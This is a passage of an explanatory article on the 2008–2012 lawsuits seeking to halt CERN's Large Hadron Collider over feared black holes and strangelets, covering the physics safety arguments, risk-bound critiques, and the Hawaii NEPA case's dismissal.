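# Lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider and what they teach courts about claims of AI catastrophe

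## The collider, the feared disasters and what a court can order

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, is the largest and most powerful particle accelerator. Between 2008 and 2012, private citizens asked courts in Zurich, Strasbourg, Hawaii and Germany to stop it or limit its energy because they feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. They lost every time, mostly on grounds unrelated to physics, but lawyers have stayed interested in the cases. In *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 article in the Tennessee Law Review, the American law professor Eric E. Johnson expected judges to face doomsday claims about other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines. Claims of that kind reached the courts in 2026.

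### The machine and its owner

The collider belongs to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental body founded in 1954 for basic research in particle physics. At the time of the lawsuits, CERN had 20 European member states. Each state has one vote in the CERN Council, which decides most questions by simple majority. The Council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory. The United States helped pay for the collider but was an observer on the Council, without a vote.

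The collider is a ring of superconducting magnets 27 kilometres round, in a tunnel about 100 metres under the French-Swiss border. According to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*, two beams of protons travel round it in opposite directions at close to the speed of light and cross at four points, where detectors record what the collisions produce. CERN sometimes runs the ring with lead nuclei instead. The name comes from "hadrons", the term for protons, neutrons and other particles built from quarks. The feared black holes would come from proton collisions, and the feared strangelets from lead collisions.

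Physicists measure the energy of a collision in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when a potential difference of one volt accelerates it, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and a teraelectronvolt (TeV) is a million million of them. CERN designed the collider for 7 TeV per beam. Because the beams meet head-on, the two energies add up:

7 TeV + 7 TeV = 14 TeV ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ joules

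The engineers built a collider because, when a single beam hits a stationary target, the energy available for making new particles grows only with the square root of the beam's energy.

By everyday standards, 14 TeV is a tiny amount of energy. A one-kilogram weight that falls one metre releases 9.8 joules, according to CERN's *LHC the guide* (2017), and that is more than four million times as much. CERN's *The LHC demystified or how to dispel misconceptions about the accelerator* compares a single TeV to the energy of a mosquito in flight. The collider is unusual because it packs the energy of a dozen or so mosquitoes into a space far smaller than an atom. Both sides of the dispute could therefore describe the machine truthfully and leave opposite impressions, depending on whether they emphasised the amount of energy or its concentration.

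By CERN's account, the first protons went round the ring on 10 September 2008, but on 19 September a bad connection between two magnets disabled part of the machine. Repairs delayed the first collisions until 23 November 2009. Collisions at 7 TeV, half the design energy, began on 30 March 2010. The collider reached 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022, slightly below the design energy of 14 TeV. The judge in Hawaii dismissed the suit there while the machine was broken, and Germany's highest court ruled forty days before the 7 TeV collisions began.

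### What the plaintiffs feared

The Hawaii complaint named three disasters. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii listed them in the order that ended the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008).

The best known of the feared disasters is the micro black hole. A black hole is matter packed so densely that not even light can escape its gravity; the ones astronomers study form when very large stars collapse. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the collider cannot make one. Under some speculative theories in which space has extra hidden dimensions, two colliding protons could produce a microscopic black hole, but it would disintegrate at once. The plaintiffs feared that one might survive, stay inside the Earth and grow by pulling in the matter around it. In the German case, the complainant thought that, at worst, the planet might have less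 than five years left.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains up, down and strange quarks in nearly equal numbers, whereas ordinary matter contains up and down quarks. According to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, most theoretical work predicts that a strangelet would turn back into ordinary matter in less than a billionth of a second. The fear is that one could last and convert the ordinary matter it meets into more strangelets. Johnson quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who described the whole Earth ending up as an inert, extremely dense sphere about a hundred metres across.

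Magnetic monopoles are the most obscure of the three. Every ordinary magnet has a north and a south pole, and a monopole would be a particle with only one. Nobody has shown that such particles exist, but in some speculative theories they could make protons decay. The plaintiffs feared a runaway reaction that would consume the Earth's matter.

Johnson found two further scenarios in the litigation. In a "vacuum bubble", space itself would shift into a more stable state in which people could not exist, destroying the universe and not just the planet. A "bosenova", an explosion of the liquid helium that cools the magnets, would destroy only a piece of Switzerland and France. CERN's main answer to all the scenarios except the bosenova is the cosmic-ray argument, that nature has long produced such collisions without destroying planets or stars.

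### Where a lawsuit can end

A lawsuit can fail at several points before anyone calls a physicist to the stand, and most of the collider suits did.

A court first needs jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the case. Subject-matter jurisdiction is power over the kind of dispute. US federal district courts have it only where a statute grants it, and the person who sues must show that one does. Personal jurisdiction is power over the particular defendant, who must have some real connection with the place where the court sits. A laboratory in Geneva has no obvious connection with Hawaii. Johnson thought a court in Illinois would have been a better choice, because Fermilab, a US government physics laboratory there, was to handle a large share of the collider's data.

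Some defendants also have immunity, which is freedom from being sued in a country's courts. States commonly grant it to the international organisations they set up, so that no single member can control the organisation through its own judges. CERN holds immunity by treaty in its member states for its official activities, so the courts closest to the collider could not try it. It has no immunity in the United States, but the courts there were across the Atlantic. Several plaintiffs got around this problem by suing a government that belonged to CERN or had given it money.

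Standing is a plaintiff's right to bring a case. *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, lists the three things US federal courts require for standing: an actual injury, a causal link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling for the plaintiff would remedy the injury. German constitutional law has a different test with a similar function. A person who complains to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) must explain in enough detail why a violation of her own rights appears possible.

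If a suit clears these barriers, the court reaches the merits, which in a collider case are whether the danger is real and whether the law forbids someone to create it. A judge who dismisses a suit for lack of jurisdiction, or because the defendant is immune, has not ruled on whether black holes are a danger. A plaintiff who wins on the merits still needs a remedy, meaning an order that the court has the power to make and that would do some good.

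### Damages, injunctions and the problem of time

The usual remedy in a civil suit is damages, money that the defendant pays for harm already done. Damages are useless if the harm is the end of the world, because no one would be left to award or collect them. The threat of damages would not make anyone more careful either, since a laboratory director who expects to die along with everyone else if the experiment goes wrong has nothing more to fear from a judgment.

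That leaves the injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. American courts grant injunctions when money would be an inadequate remedy, but they seldom grant one merely because an activity is risky. Johnson gives two reasons. First, in an ordinary negligence suit the injury has already happened and the parties argue about fault, whereas in a suit over a risk the injury itself is in doubt. Second, regulators and the police usually deal with dangerous conduct, so few people need to ask a judge to forbid it. But no regulator anywhere was responsible for licensing particle accelerators against planetary risk.

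Courts have made exceptions, and Johnson considers *Harris Stanley Coal*, a Kentucky dispute that a federal appeals court decided in 1946, the closest to the collider case. A railway wanted to stop a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above its tracks. Experts were evenly split on whether there was a danger. The trial judge refused the injunction, reasoning that a landslide would kill people only through an unlikely coincidence of time and place. The appeals court accepted that the odds were against a disaster but reversed him because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

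The Kentucky case differs from the collider cases, though the sentence seems to fit both. Everyone in Kentucky knew that mountainsides slide and that trains ran below this one, so the experts disagreed about how likely a familiar kind of accident was. In the collider cases, the two sides disagreed about whether the accident could happen at all. If courts forbade gambling "at whatever odds" with a danger that might not even be possible, anyone with a frightening enough theory could stop almost anything.

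The plaintiffs were also short of time. A full trial can take years, and they wanted an order before CERN raised the energy of the beams. American courts can issue a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case has been tried, and a judge may hear the request as little as ten days after the defendant receives notice of it. Courts word the test differently, but in Johnson's account it always depends on how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how badly the plaintiff needs protection in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. In one version, the plaintiff need only raise "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardship tips "sharply" in the plaintiff's favour.

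European courts can also issue urgent temporary orders. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg calls them interim measures, and German administrative courts can issue them too. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, accepted that the complainant could challenge the refusal of a temporary order before finishing her main lawsuit, because no final judgment was likely before the collider reached the energy she feared. The court reasoned that if she turned out to be right, the loss of her rights would be irreversible.

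### The cases

None of the people who sued worked at the collider. Walter Wagner, who brought the Hawaii case with the Spanish science writer Luis Sancho, was a retired radiation safety officer (Scientific American, *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*). In 1999 and 2000, Wagner had sued in California and then in New York to stop an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island (Cartlidge, 2010, *Law and the end of the world*). The California court said that it had no jurisdiction over events in New York, and the New York court dismissed the second suit because the first was still under way. The complainant in the main German case, named in the court papers as Schröter, was a German citizen who lived in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. A plaintiff of the same name had already sued CERN there.

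The table lists the LHC rulings in order. The last one drew press coverage as far away as the United States, including Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

| Court | Year | Who sued whom | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| District Court, Zurich | 2008 | Schröter v. CERN | Dismissed: CERN has treaty immunity |
| European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg | 2008 | Goritschnig v. Austria | Refused interim measures without reasons |
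| Administrative courts, Cologne and Münster | 2008 | Schröter v. Germany | Refused urgent order; appeal failed |
| Federal district court, Hawaii | 2008 | Sancho and Wagner v. US Department of Energy, National Science Foundation, Fermilab and CERN | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction |
| Federal Constitutional Court, Karlsruhe | 2010 | Schröter v. Germany | Declined to hear the complaint |
| Federal appeals court, Ninth Circuit | 2010 | Wagner v. US Department of Energy and others | Upheld dismissal: no standing shown |
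| Administrative courts, Cologne and Münster | 2011 and 2012 | Private plaintiff v. Germany | Rejected claim, then the appeal |

Suppose that one of these suits had cleared every barrier and come before a judge as a request for a preliminary injunction. The judge could weigh the hardships quickly. An order would idle thousands of people and delay one of the most expensive experiments ever built, perhaps by years, but the harm alleged on the other side is everyone's death. The decision would then depend on whether the plaintiffs had raised a serious question, and the judge would have no good way to decide that. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who helped write its safety review, doubted that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow the main technical paper behind it. Johnson, who had spent far longer with the material than any judge would, could follow much of the argument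 but did not feel able to rule on which side was right. Calling experts would not settle the question either, because most people who understood the subject had made their careers in it, and those who believed the warnings feared for their lives. The cases therefore raise a broader question about what a court should do when the alleged harm is total, the probability is disputed, and the judge cannot check the science.

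## 1999 to 2008: the safety argument the courts were shown

CERN's safety argument began as a response to fears about a different machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start it in 1999. Scientific American ran an article about RHIC in March, and many worried readers wrote to the magazine. The July issue carried a letter from Walter Wagner, later a plaintiff in Hawaii, who asked about black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that RHIC could not make a black hole but might make strangelets, which he called a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a strangelet disaster was not plausible, but newspapers soon ran stories about how RHIC might end the world.

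Wagner's two suits against RHIC had both failed on procedural grounds by June 2001, so the only people who examined the physics were physicists.

### The strangelet reports

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four of them for a report, and Wilczek was one of the four. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that a strangelet could be dangerous only if four things were true at once:

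- Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star.
- Very small lumps of it last for a while too, since a collision could only make small ones.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
- The lump has a negative electric charge.

The charge matters because atomic nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and come to rest harmlessly in the nearest solid, much like an ordinary atom. A negative one would attract nuclei and might absorb them. Theory counted against all four conditions, and Jaffe and colleagues thought this was enough to settle the matter.

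Jaffe and colleagues also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that are mostly protons but include some heavier nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, so cosmic-ray iron has been striking iron in its surface for about five billion years. They estimated that the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ of these collisions at the energies of earlier accelerators. For the vacuum bubble, they counted every cosmic-ray collision whose effects would have reached us by now, about 10⁴⁷ at RHIC's energies. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹, so they put the chance of a bubble below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

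In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out a gap in the Moon argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes flies onward at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break apart against the next nucleus it hit. But RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest, and it could then start absorbing matter.

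So they looked for head-on collisions in nature and found them in deep space, where two cosmic rays occasionally run into each other. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed a new star. It would then convert the star, probably in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From that rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a single RHIC collision making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹:

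2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year

They turned this into the statement that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

This bound also had a gap, which Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged in a revised version of their report. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second and still decay long before any star formed around it. It would then have time to do harm on Long Island, while strangelets like it made in space would decay without leaving any trace for astronomers to see. They considered the assumptions under which either bound failed far-fetched, and went back to relying on theory.

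### What a small probability is worth

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought both teams had badly misread their own numbers. The easiest mistake to see is in the supposedly safe period of 500 million years. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over that period, so it doesn't exclude even the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, then did a sum for RHIC's planned ten years:

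2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ people = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a gamble with the same expected toll is at least as bad. The weakest of the Moon bounds, one in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of the Brookhaven team's report described bounds of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. The team withdrew such remarks after Kent complained. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new government approval for RHIC based on the revised case. In April 2003, its website still directed readers to the old version.

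Kent was careful about what his sum meant. A bound is the largest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and the real risk can be far smaller. If current theory is right, he wrote, it is exactly zero. His question was whether the bounds were reassuring on their own, as both teams had originally suggested, and he compared them with British rules on nuclear waste. Those rules do not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing a handful of people. Scaled up to the whole population, that becomes 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations brings it down to about 10⁻²². Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three authors of the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. (The American judge Richard Posner did a similar sum in 2004 and decided that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.)

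Kent seems clearly right about the arithmetic. His criticism doesn't affect the theoretical case for safety, but it means the reassurance given to the public depended on that case much more than the first reports had implied. The theoretical case on black holes would soon change.

### Black holes become possible

In 1999 the theoretical case for safety looked unassailable. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force. Like everyone who did this calculation, they assumed that space has three dimensions. According to Johnson, the original report called an accelerator powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

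Two years later, some theorists dropped that assumption. Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and separately Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, worked out what would happen if space had extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. Gravity would look weak at everyday distances because most of it spreads into the extra dimensions. Up close it would be far stronger. In a world with D dimensions, counting time as one, the pull between two objects closer together than the size of the extra dimensions follows

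force ∝ 1 / r^(D−2)

In the usual four dimensions, gravity follows Newton's inverse-square law, so halving the distance between two objects makes the pull four times stronger. In six dimensions, the pull would become sixteen times stronger. Two protons that collide hard enough might then get close enough to form a black hole, and Giddings suggested that the LHC could make one every second.

CERN needed a new argument, and a panel it had appointed published one in 2003. The panel accepted that under these theories the collider would make black holes, but said they would vanish at once. Stephen Hawking had argued in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass. Smaller black holes are hotter and radiate faster, so one the size of a subatomic particle should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

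Nobody has observed this radiation coming from a black hole. In 2003 the mathematician Adam Helfer argued that Hawking's prediction rested on dubious assumptions. Physicists found it harder to ignore William Unruh, who had done much to establish the prediction. In 2004 he and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Wagner seized on the paper. Unruh told the New York Times that the critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Three years later, in the summary of a talk, he called Hawking's original derivation nonsense but said the effect itself was almost certainly right.

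*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes experimenters abandoning old safety arguments and adopting new ones as physics changed. The article adds that this does not make the LHC dangerous. Still, the history gives an outsider a reason to discount the experts' confidence, since they were just as confident in 1999 about a claim that lasted two years.

### The 2008 argument

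In 2007 CERN set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group to review the question. One member, Michelangelo Mangano, also worked with Giddings on a long paper about what would happen if Hawking were wrong. The group's report and the paper both came out in June 2008. Wagner and Luis Sancho had filed their suit in Hawaii that March, when CERN's main published defence was still the 2003 report, and the newer argument was only weeks old when the court received it.

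The group's report begins by counting. To match a 14 TeV collision at the LHC, a cosmic-ray proton, which hits a stationary target, needs

(14 TeV)² ÷ (2 × 0.00094 TeV) ≈ 100,000 TeV, or 10¹⁷ electronvolts

where 0.00094 TeV is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Cosmic rays go up to about 10²⁰ electronvolts. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, took the measured rate of those above the threshold, 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, and multiplied it by the Earth's surface area. That makes about 250,000 hits every second. Over 4.5 billion years it adds up to more than 3 × 10²², against roughly 10¹⁷ collisions planned for each of the LHC's two main detectors. Nature has therefore run the LHC's whole programme on the Earth about 100,000 times. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface, which brings the count to a billion, and all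 the stars in the visible universe bring it to about 10³¹.

Ellis and colleagues needed little more than this argument for vacuum bubbles and magnetic monopoles. A bubble would spread however fast the original collision was moving, and a monopole would have such a strong magnetic charge that the Earth would stop it. For strangelets, they used eight years of results from RHIC, which showed that heavy-ion collisions produce matter at more than a trillion degrees. A strangelet would fall apart at a small fraction of that temperature, so they compared making one to making an ice cube in a furnace. LHC collisions would be at least as hot and have a lower density of protons and neutrons, the particles needed to build a strangelet, so they should be less likely than RHIC's to make one.

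The safety argument was harder to make for black holes because of the speed problem that Dar and colleagues had noticed in 1999. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth, hit about one particle and carry on into space. A few made at the LHC might move slower than 11 kilometres a second, too slow to escape the Earth's gravity. The Earth's survival of cosmic rays therefore doesn't show what a neutral black hole would do if it stayed.

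Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave a second reason to expect black holes to decay, one that does not depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum physics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from two quarks has only the conserved quantities those quarks had, so it should be able to turn back into ordinary particles.

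Even if this is wrong too, most of the black holes would start out charged, because quarks carry electric charge. Physicists have measured for decades how matter slows charged particles, and the Earth would stop a charged black hole of up to about 7 TeV. The Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. Since both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, charged black holes must be harmless.

Only a black hole that is both stable and neutral is left. It would have to lose its charge by a quantum process closely related to Hawking's radiation while somehow not radiating. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they assumed it anyway and calculated how fast such a black hole would grow inside the Earth. As it moves it sweeps out a tube of matter, and its mass increases at the rate

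dM/dt = π r² ρ v

where r is the distance from which it can capture matter, ρ is the density of its surroundings and v is its speed. At first r is much smaller than an atom, and most of an atom is empty space. The growth time depends on how far the extra-strong gravity reaches, and so on the number of dimensions. The sizes below assume the simplest version of the theory, in which the extra dimensions are not warped. The times are the shortest that Giddings and Mangano could justify, as Johnson reports them.

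| Dimensions, including time | Size of the extra dimensions | Shortest time until the Earth is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Possible only with strong warping | 300,000 years |
| 6 | About half a millimetre | Very long in human terms, but much shorter than the Sun's remaining life |
| 7 | About 4 millionths of a millimetre | 6 billion years |
| 8 or more | 10 billionths of a millimetre or less | Many billions of years |

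The Sun will probably swallow the Earth within about six billion years, so the last two rows are no cause for concern. The first two rows are, so Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs for those cases. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. If cosmic rays made stable black holes with far-reaching gravity, they would destroy white dwarfs in much less than a billion years, but astronomers know that some white dwarfs are at least a billion years old.

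If the extra-strong gravity reaches less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole grows too slowly to matter on Earth. If it reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs. These ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also made assumptions that worked against their own conclusion, using the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.

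Only some white dwarfs are useful as evidence that the collider is safe. Many have magnetic fields that would sap a cosmic ray's energy before it hit the surface, and others may not be dense enough to stop a black hole. Johnson counts eight known white dwarfs with the right mass, magnetic field and age. Neutron stars are denser but have even stronger magnetic fields. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered black holes produced there by neutrinos, which magnetic fields don't affect, and black holes produced in a companion star that then fly into the neutron star.

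Johnson's sharpest complaint is that the conclusion became stronger as it passed up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger", and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee said that their work excluded "any possibility" of it. Johnson also accuses the safety group of abandoning the evaporation argument and treating the Earth's survival as proof of safety. This is partly unfair, because their report still gives evaporation as the expected outcome and discusses the speed problem openly. But the figure of 100,000 LHC programmes provides little evidence that a neutral black hole, the one case still in dispute, would be safe.

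### Rössler and Plaga

Two critics of the black-hole argument drew replies from physicists. Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen had trained in immunology and was known for his work on chaos theory. In a 2007 paper, he reinterpreted the Schwarzschild metric, the standard description of space and time around a black hole, and argued on that basis that CERN's black holes would endanger the planet. He also disagreed about how fast they would grow, calculating that the world might end a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions.

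Two journals rejected Rössler's work, and CERN's scientists never answered it formally. Instead, CERN asked Hermann Nicolai of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics to comment. Nicolai called the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. He and a colleague, Domenico Giulini, explained why in two short notes, which CERN put on a website about its environmental record. Rössler had predicted a cool reception because the warning came from people with almost no credentials in the field.

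Rainer Plaga was harder to dismiss. He was an astrophysicist who worked for the German government, though he wrote as a private person, and he called Giddings and Mangano's paper excellent. Seven weeks after it appeared, he gave two separate arguments that it left "a residual catastrophic risk".

One came from a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which microscopic black holes can last much longer than Hawking's theory predicts. Plaga argued that in this model a black hole might grow quickly inside the Earth but leave white dwarfs intact, so the survival of the eight stars would not be evidence that the Earth was safe. Such a black hole might also release the energy of 12 megatons of TNT every second, which near Geneva would look like a large nuclear explosion.

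His other reason was that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes at least three times as large as the Planck scale, where physicists expect the ordinary picture of space and time to break down. Plaga thought this limit was reasonable for research but not for assessing a catastrophe. Nobody can reliably predict how smaller black holes behave, and some might pass through a white dwarf without stopping.

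Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, shortly before the LHC was due to start. They said that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently, that one of their own equations already excluded his scenario, and that its physical basis looked implausible. Plaga denied the inconsistency. In 2009 Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, gave a better answer to the first objection. They re-examined their own model and argued that it did not lead to catastrophic growth at the LHC, which leaves little of that objection.

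Giddings and Mangano did not mention the second objection, and Johnson, writing in late 2009, knew of no reply from CERN. For the objection to hold, the black hole has to exist, fail to decay, lose its charge, be too small for a white dwarf to stop and still grow inside the Earth. Needing all of these conditions is a good reason to think the scenario very unlikely, but it does not show that the objection is wrong. Plaga suggested raising the energy in small steps rather than cancelling the experiment. CERN did start at half the design energy after the accident of September 2008, but it did so because of the magnets.

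### What running the collider has shown

John Ellis told colleagues in August 2008 that the best answer to the critics was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks everyone would know the safety group was right. The LHC has now been colliding protons, with long breaks, for more than 15 years. CERN planned to end the current run in the summer of 2026 and spend about four years on an upgrade, mainly to produce more collisions.

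Physicists have also looked for black holes of the kind predicted in 2001, which would evaporate inside a detector in a burst of many particles. In 2018 the team behind CMS, one of the two main detectors, reported no unexplained excess of such bursts in its 2016 data. In several models with extra dimensions, this ruled out black holes with minimum masses of up to about 10 TeV. The result makes those models less likely to hold at energies the LHC can reach, and the LHC cannot make black holes unless something like them is true. But it is only indirect evidence about the black hole the plaintiffs feared, which would never evaporate and so would not produce a burst.

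The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than Ellis suggested. It does count against Rössler's five-year figure, because at least ten years have passed since the LHC came close to full energy in 2015. But it provides almost no evidence about the five-dimensional case, in which a trapped black hole would need at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth. Johnson thought Ellis must have known this, since the calculation was in the paper that Ellis's own group relied on.

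Survival also has a more general weakness as evidence. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. If natural catastrophes destroyed 99 of every 100 planets, everyone alive would still be on one of the survivors and could look back on billions of years without one. To get around this, they used the time at which the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, because few later ones would last long enough for anyone to evolve. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years on average.

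Their point weakens the argument from the number of cosmic rays that have hit the Earth. It also weakens the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ figure for vacuum bubbles, since nobody would have survived a bubble's arrival to observe it. White dwarfs and supernovae are much safer evidence, because astronomers on Earth would be alive to see cosmic rays destroying distant stars. The white-dwarf argument is therefore the best empirical safety argument about black holes, setting aside the chance that it contains an undiscovered mistake.

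The safety argument also has to be checked again for each more powerful machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, did this for a proposed 100 TeV collider, with new calculations of how many black holes the Earth would trap and what would happen to white dwarfs and neutron stars.

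## 2008: the Hawaii suit and its dismissal for lack of jurisdiction

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho filed their complaint without a lawyer in the federal district court in Honolulu on 21 March 2008. Sancho, a Spanish citizen with a legal residence in Hawaii, claimed in an affidavit quoted by Johnson to be a "leading researcher in the field of Time Theory". The two men sued the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, two US agencies that had helped pay for the collider, along with Fermilab and CERN. The court's order ending the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), records the government's objection that Fermilab was a set of buildings and equipment belonging to the Department of Energy rather than a separate body.

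The Honolulu Advertiser reported that the plaintiffs wanted the collider kept idle until a safety report and an environmental assessment were ready. Wagner conceded that the court lacked jurisdiction over CERN unless CERN agreed to appear, according to the ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs Want to Stop Particle Accelerator and Earth's Oblivion*. But Fermilab supplied and maintained some of the collider's magnets, and Wagner argued that the machine could not run if a judge barred the American agencies from providing parts and help. Cuniberti (2008) recounts in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* that one of the plaintiffs told the New York Times he had added CERN to the suit to save expenses, without knowing whether it would appear.

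### Why they used an environmental law

To get an injunction, the plaintiffs needed a law that starting the collider would violate. No worldwide body issued binding safety standards for particle accelerators, so they turned to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". This environmental impact statement covers the likely effects, ways to reduce them and alternatives to the project. An agency that is unsure whether it needs one can first write a shorter environmental assessment, and can stop there if it finds no significant effect. The plaintiffs complained that the US government had never studied the collider in this way or let the public comment.

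A NEPA regulation also addressed the kind of harm the plaintiffs feared. When information was missing, Section 1502.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2007) required agencies writing an impact statement to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". However, the regulation applied only to an agency that already had to write a statement, so it did not help the plaintiffs show that the agencies had to write one for the collider.

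Johnson points out that if the plaintiffs had won, NEPA would have required only a pause, not a ban, while the agencies wrote an environmental impact statement, though opponents might have used the time to build political pressure. The agencies could then have carried on even if the statement had described a real danger. *Can NEPA save the world?*, a 2009 post on the environmental-law blog Legal Planet, quotes the Supreme Court's 1989 summary that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed — rather than unwise — agency action". By that standard, the post argues, the plaintiffs already had most of what the law could give them, because CERN had published its 2008 safety report and outside scientists had reviewed it.

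Legal Planet also credits the suit and its publicity with forcing CERN to write that report. Sancho agreed and called the suit "an unbelievable success". A CERN spokesman, James Gillies, told the press that this was "absolute nonsense", Scientific American reported. CERN had set up its safety group in 2007, before the suit, which supports Gillies's account. The publicity may still have made the group more thorough, but neither side offered evidence of this.

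### The attempt to bring in CERN

A plaintiff suing a foreign organisation has to deliver the papers to it in the legally correct way. Wagner and Sancho hired a process server to take them to CERN's headquarters, according to Boyle (2008), in *Eleventh hour legal wrangling*. CERN did not respond. On 1 July the plaintiffs asked the court to declare CERN in default for failing to answer, and on 5 August they asked for a permanent injunction against it. If the judge had agreed, they would have won an order against the collider's owner without the court examining the physics.

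On 14 August the court received a letter from Alexander Wittwer, the chargé d'affaires at the Swiss embassy in the United States, who wrote that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how the papers had been delivered. For the delivery to count, the US embassy in Switzerland had to hand them to the Swiss foreign ministry. The court planned to hear the default request on 25 September. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the entire action on 26 September without ruling on whether the papers had properly reached CERN.

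Three physicists who supported the government also had trouble with procedure. Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, both Nobel laureates, and Richard Wilson, a Harvard expert on nuclear safety and risk analysis, wanted to submit a friend-of-the-court brief, an argument from people outside the case. Wilczek had answered Wagner's letter about RHIC in 1999. Their brief said that questions about the collider's safety "have been raised, studied and answered decisively". But an early draft that ended up in the court's files called the LHC a linear accelerator and said that it would not collide nuclei. Wagner derided the physicists as "way off the wall on the facts". The physicists' lawyer promised to correct the mistakes and said that Glashow had spotted them too.

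Gillmor first refused the brief because nothing showed that the three physicists had been involved in filing it. They then supplied affidavits, and she accepted the brief on 26 September, the day she dismissed the case. She wrote that she had considered it, but none of her reasons for the dismissal depended on physics.

### The hearing

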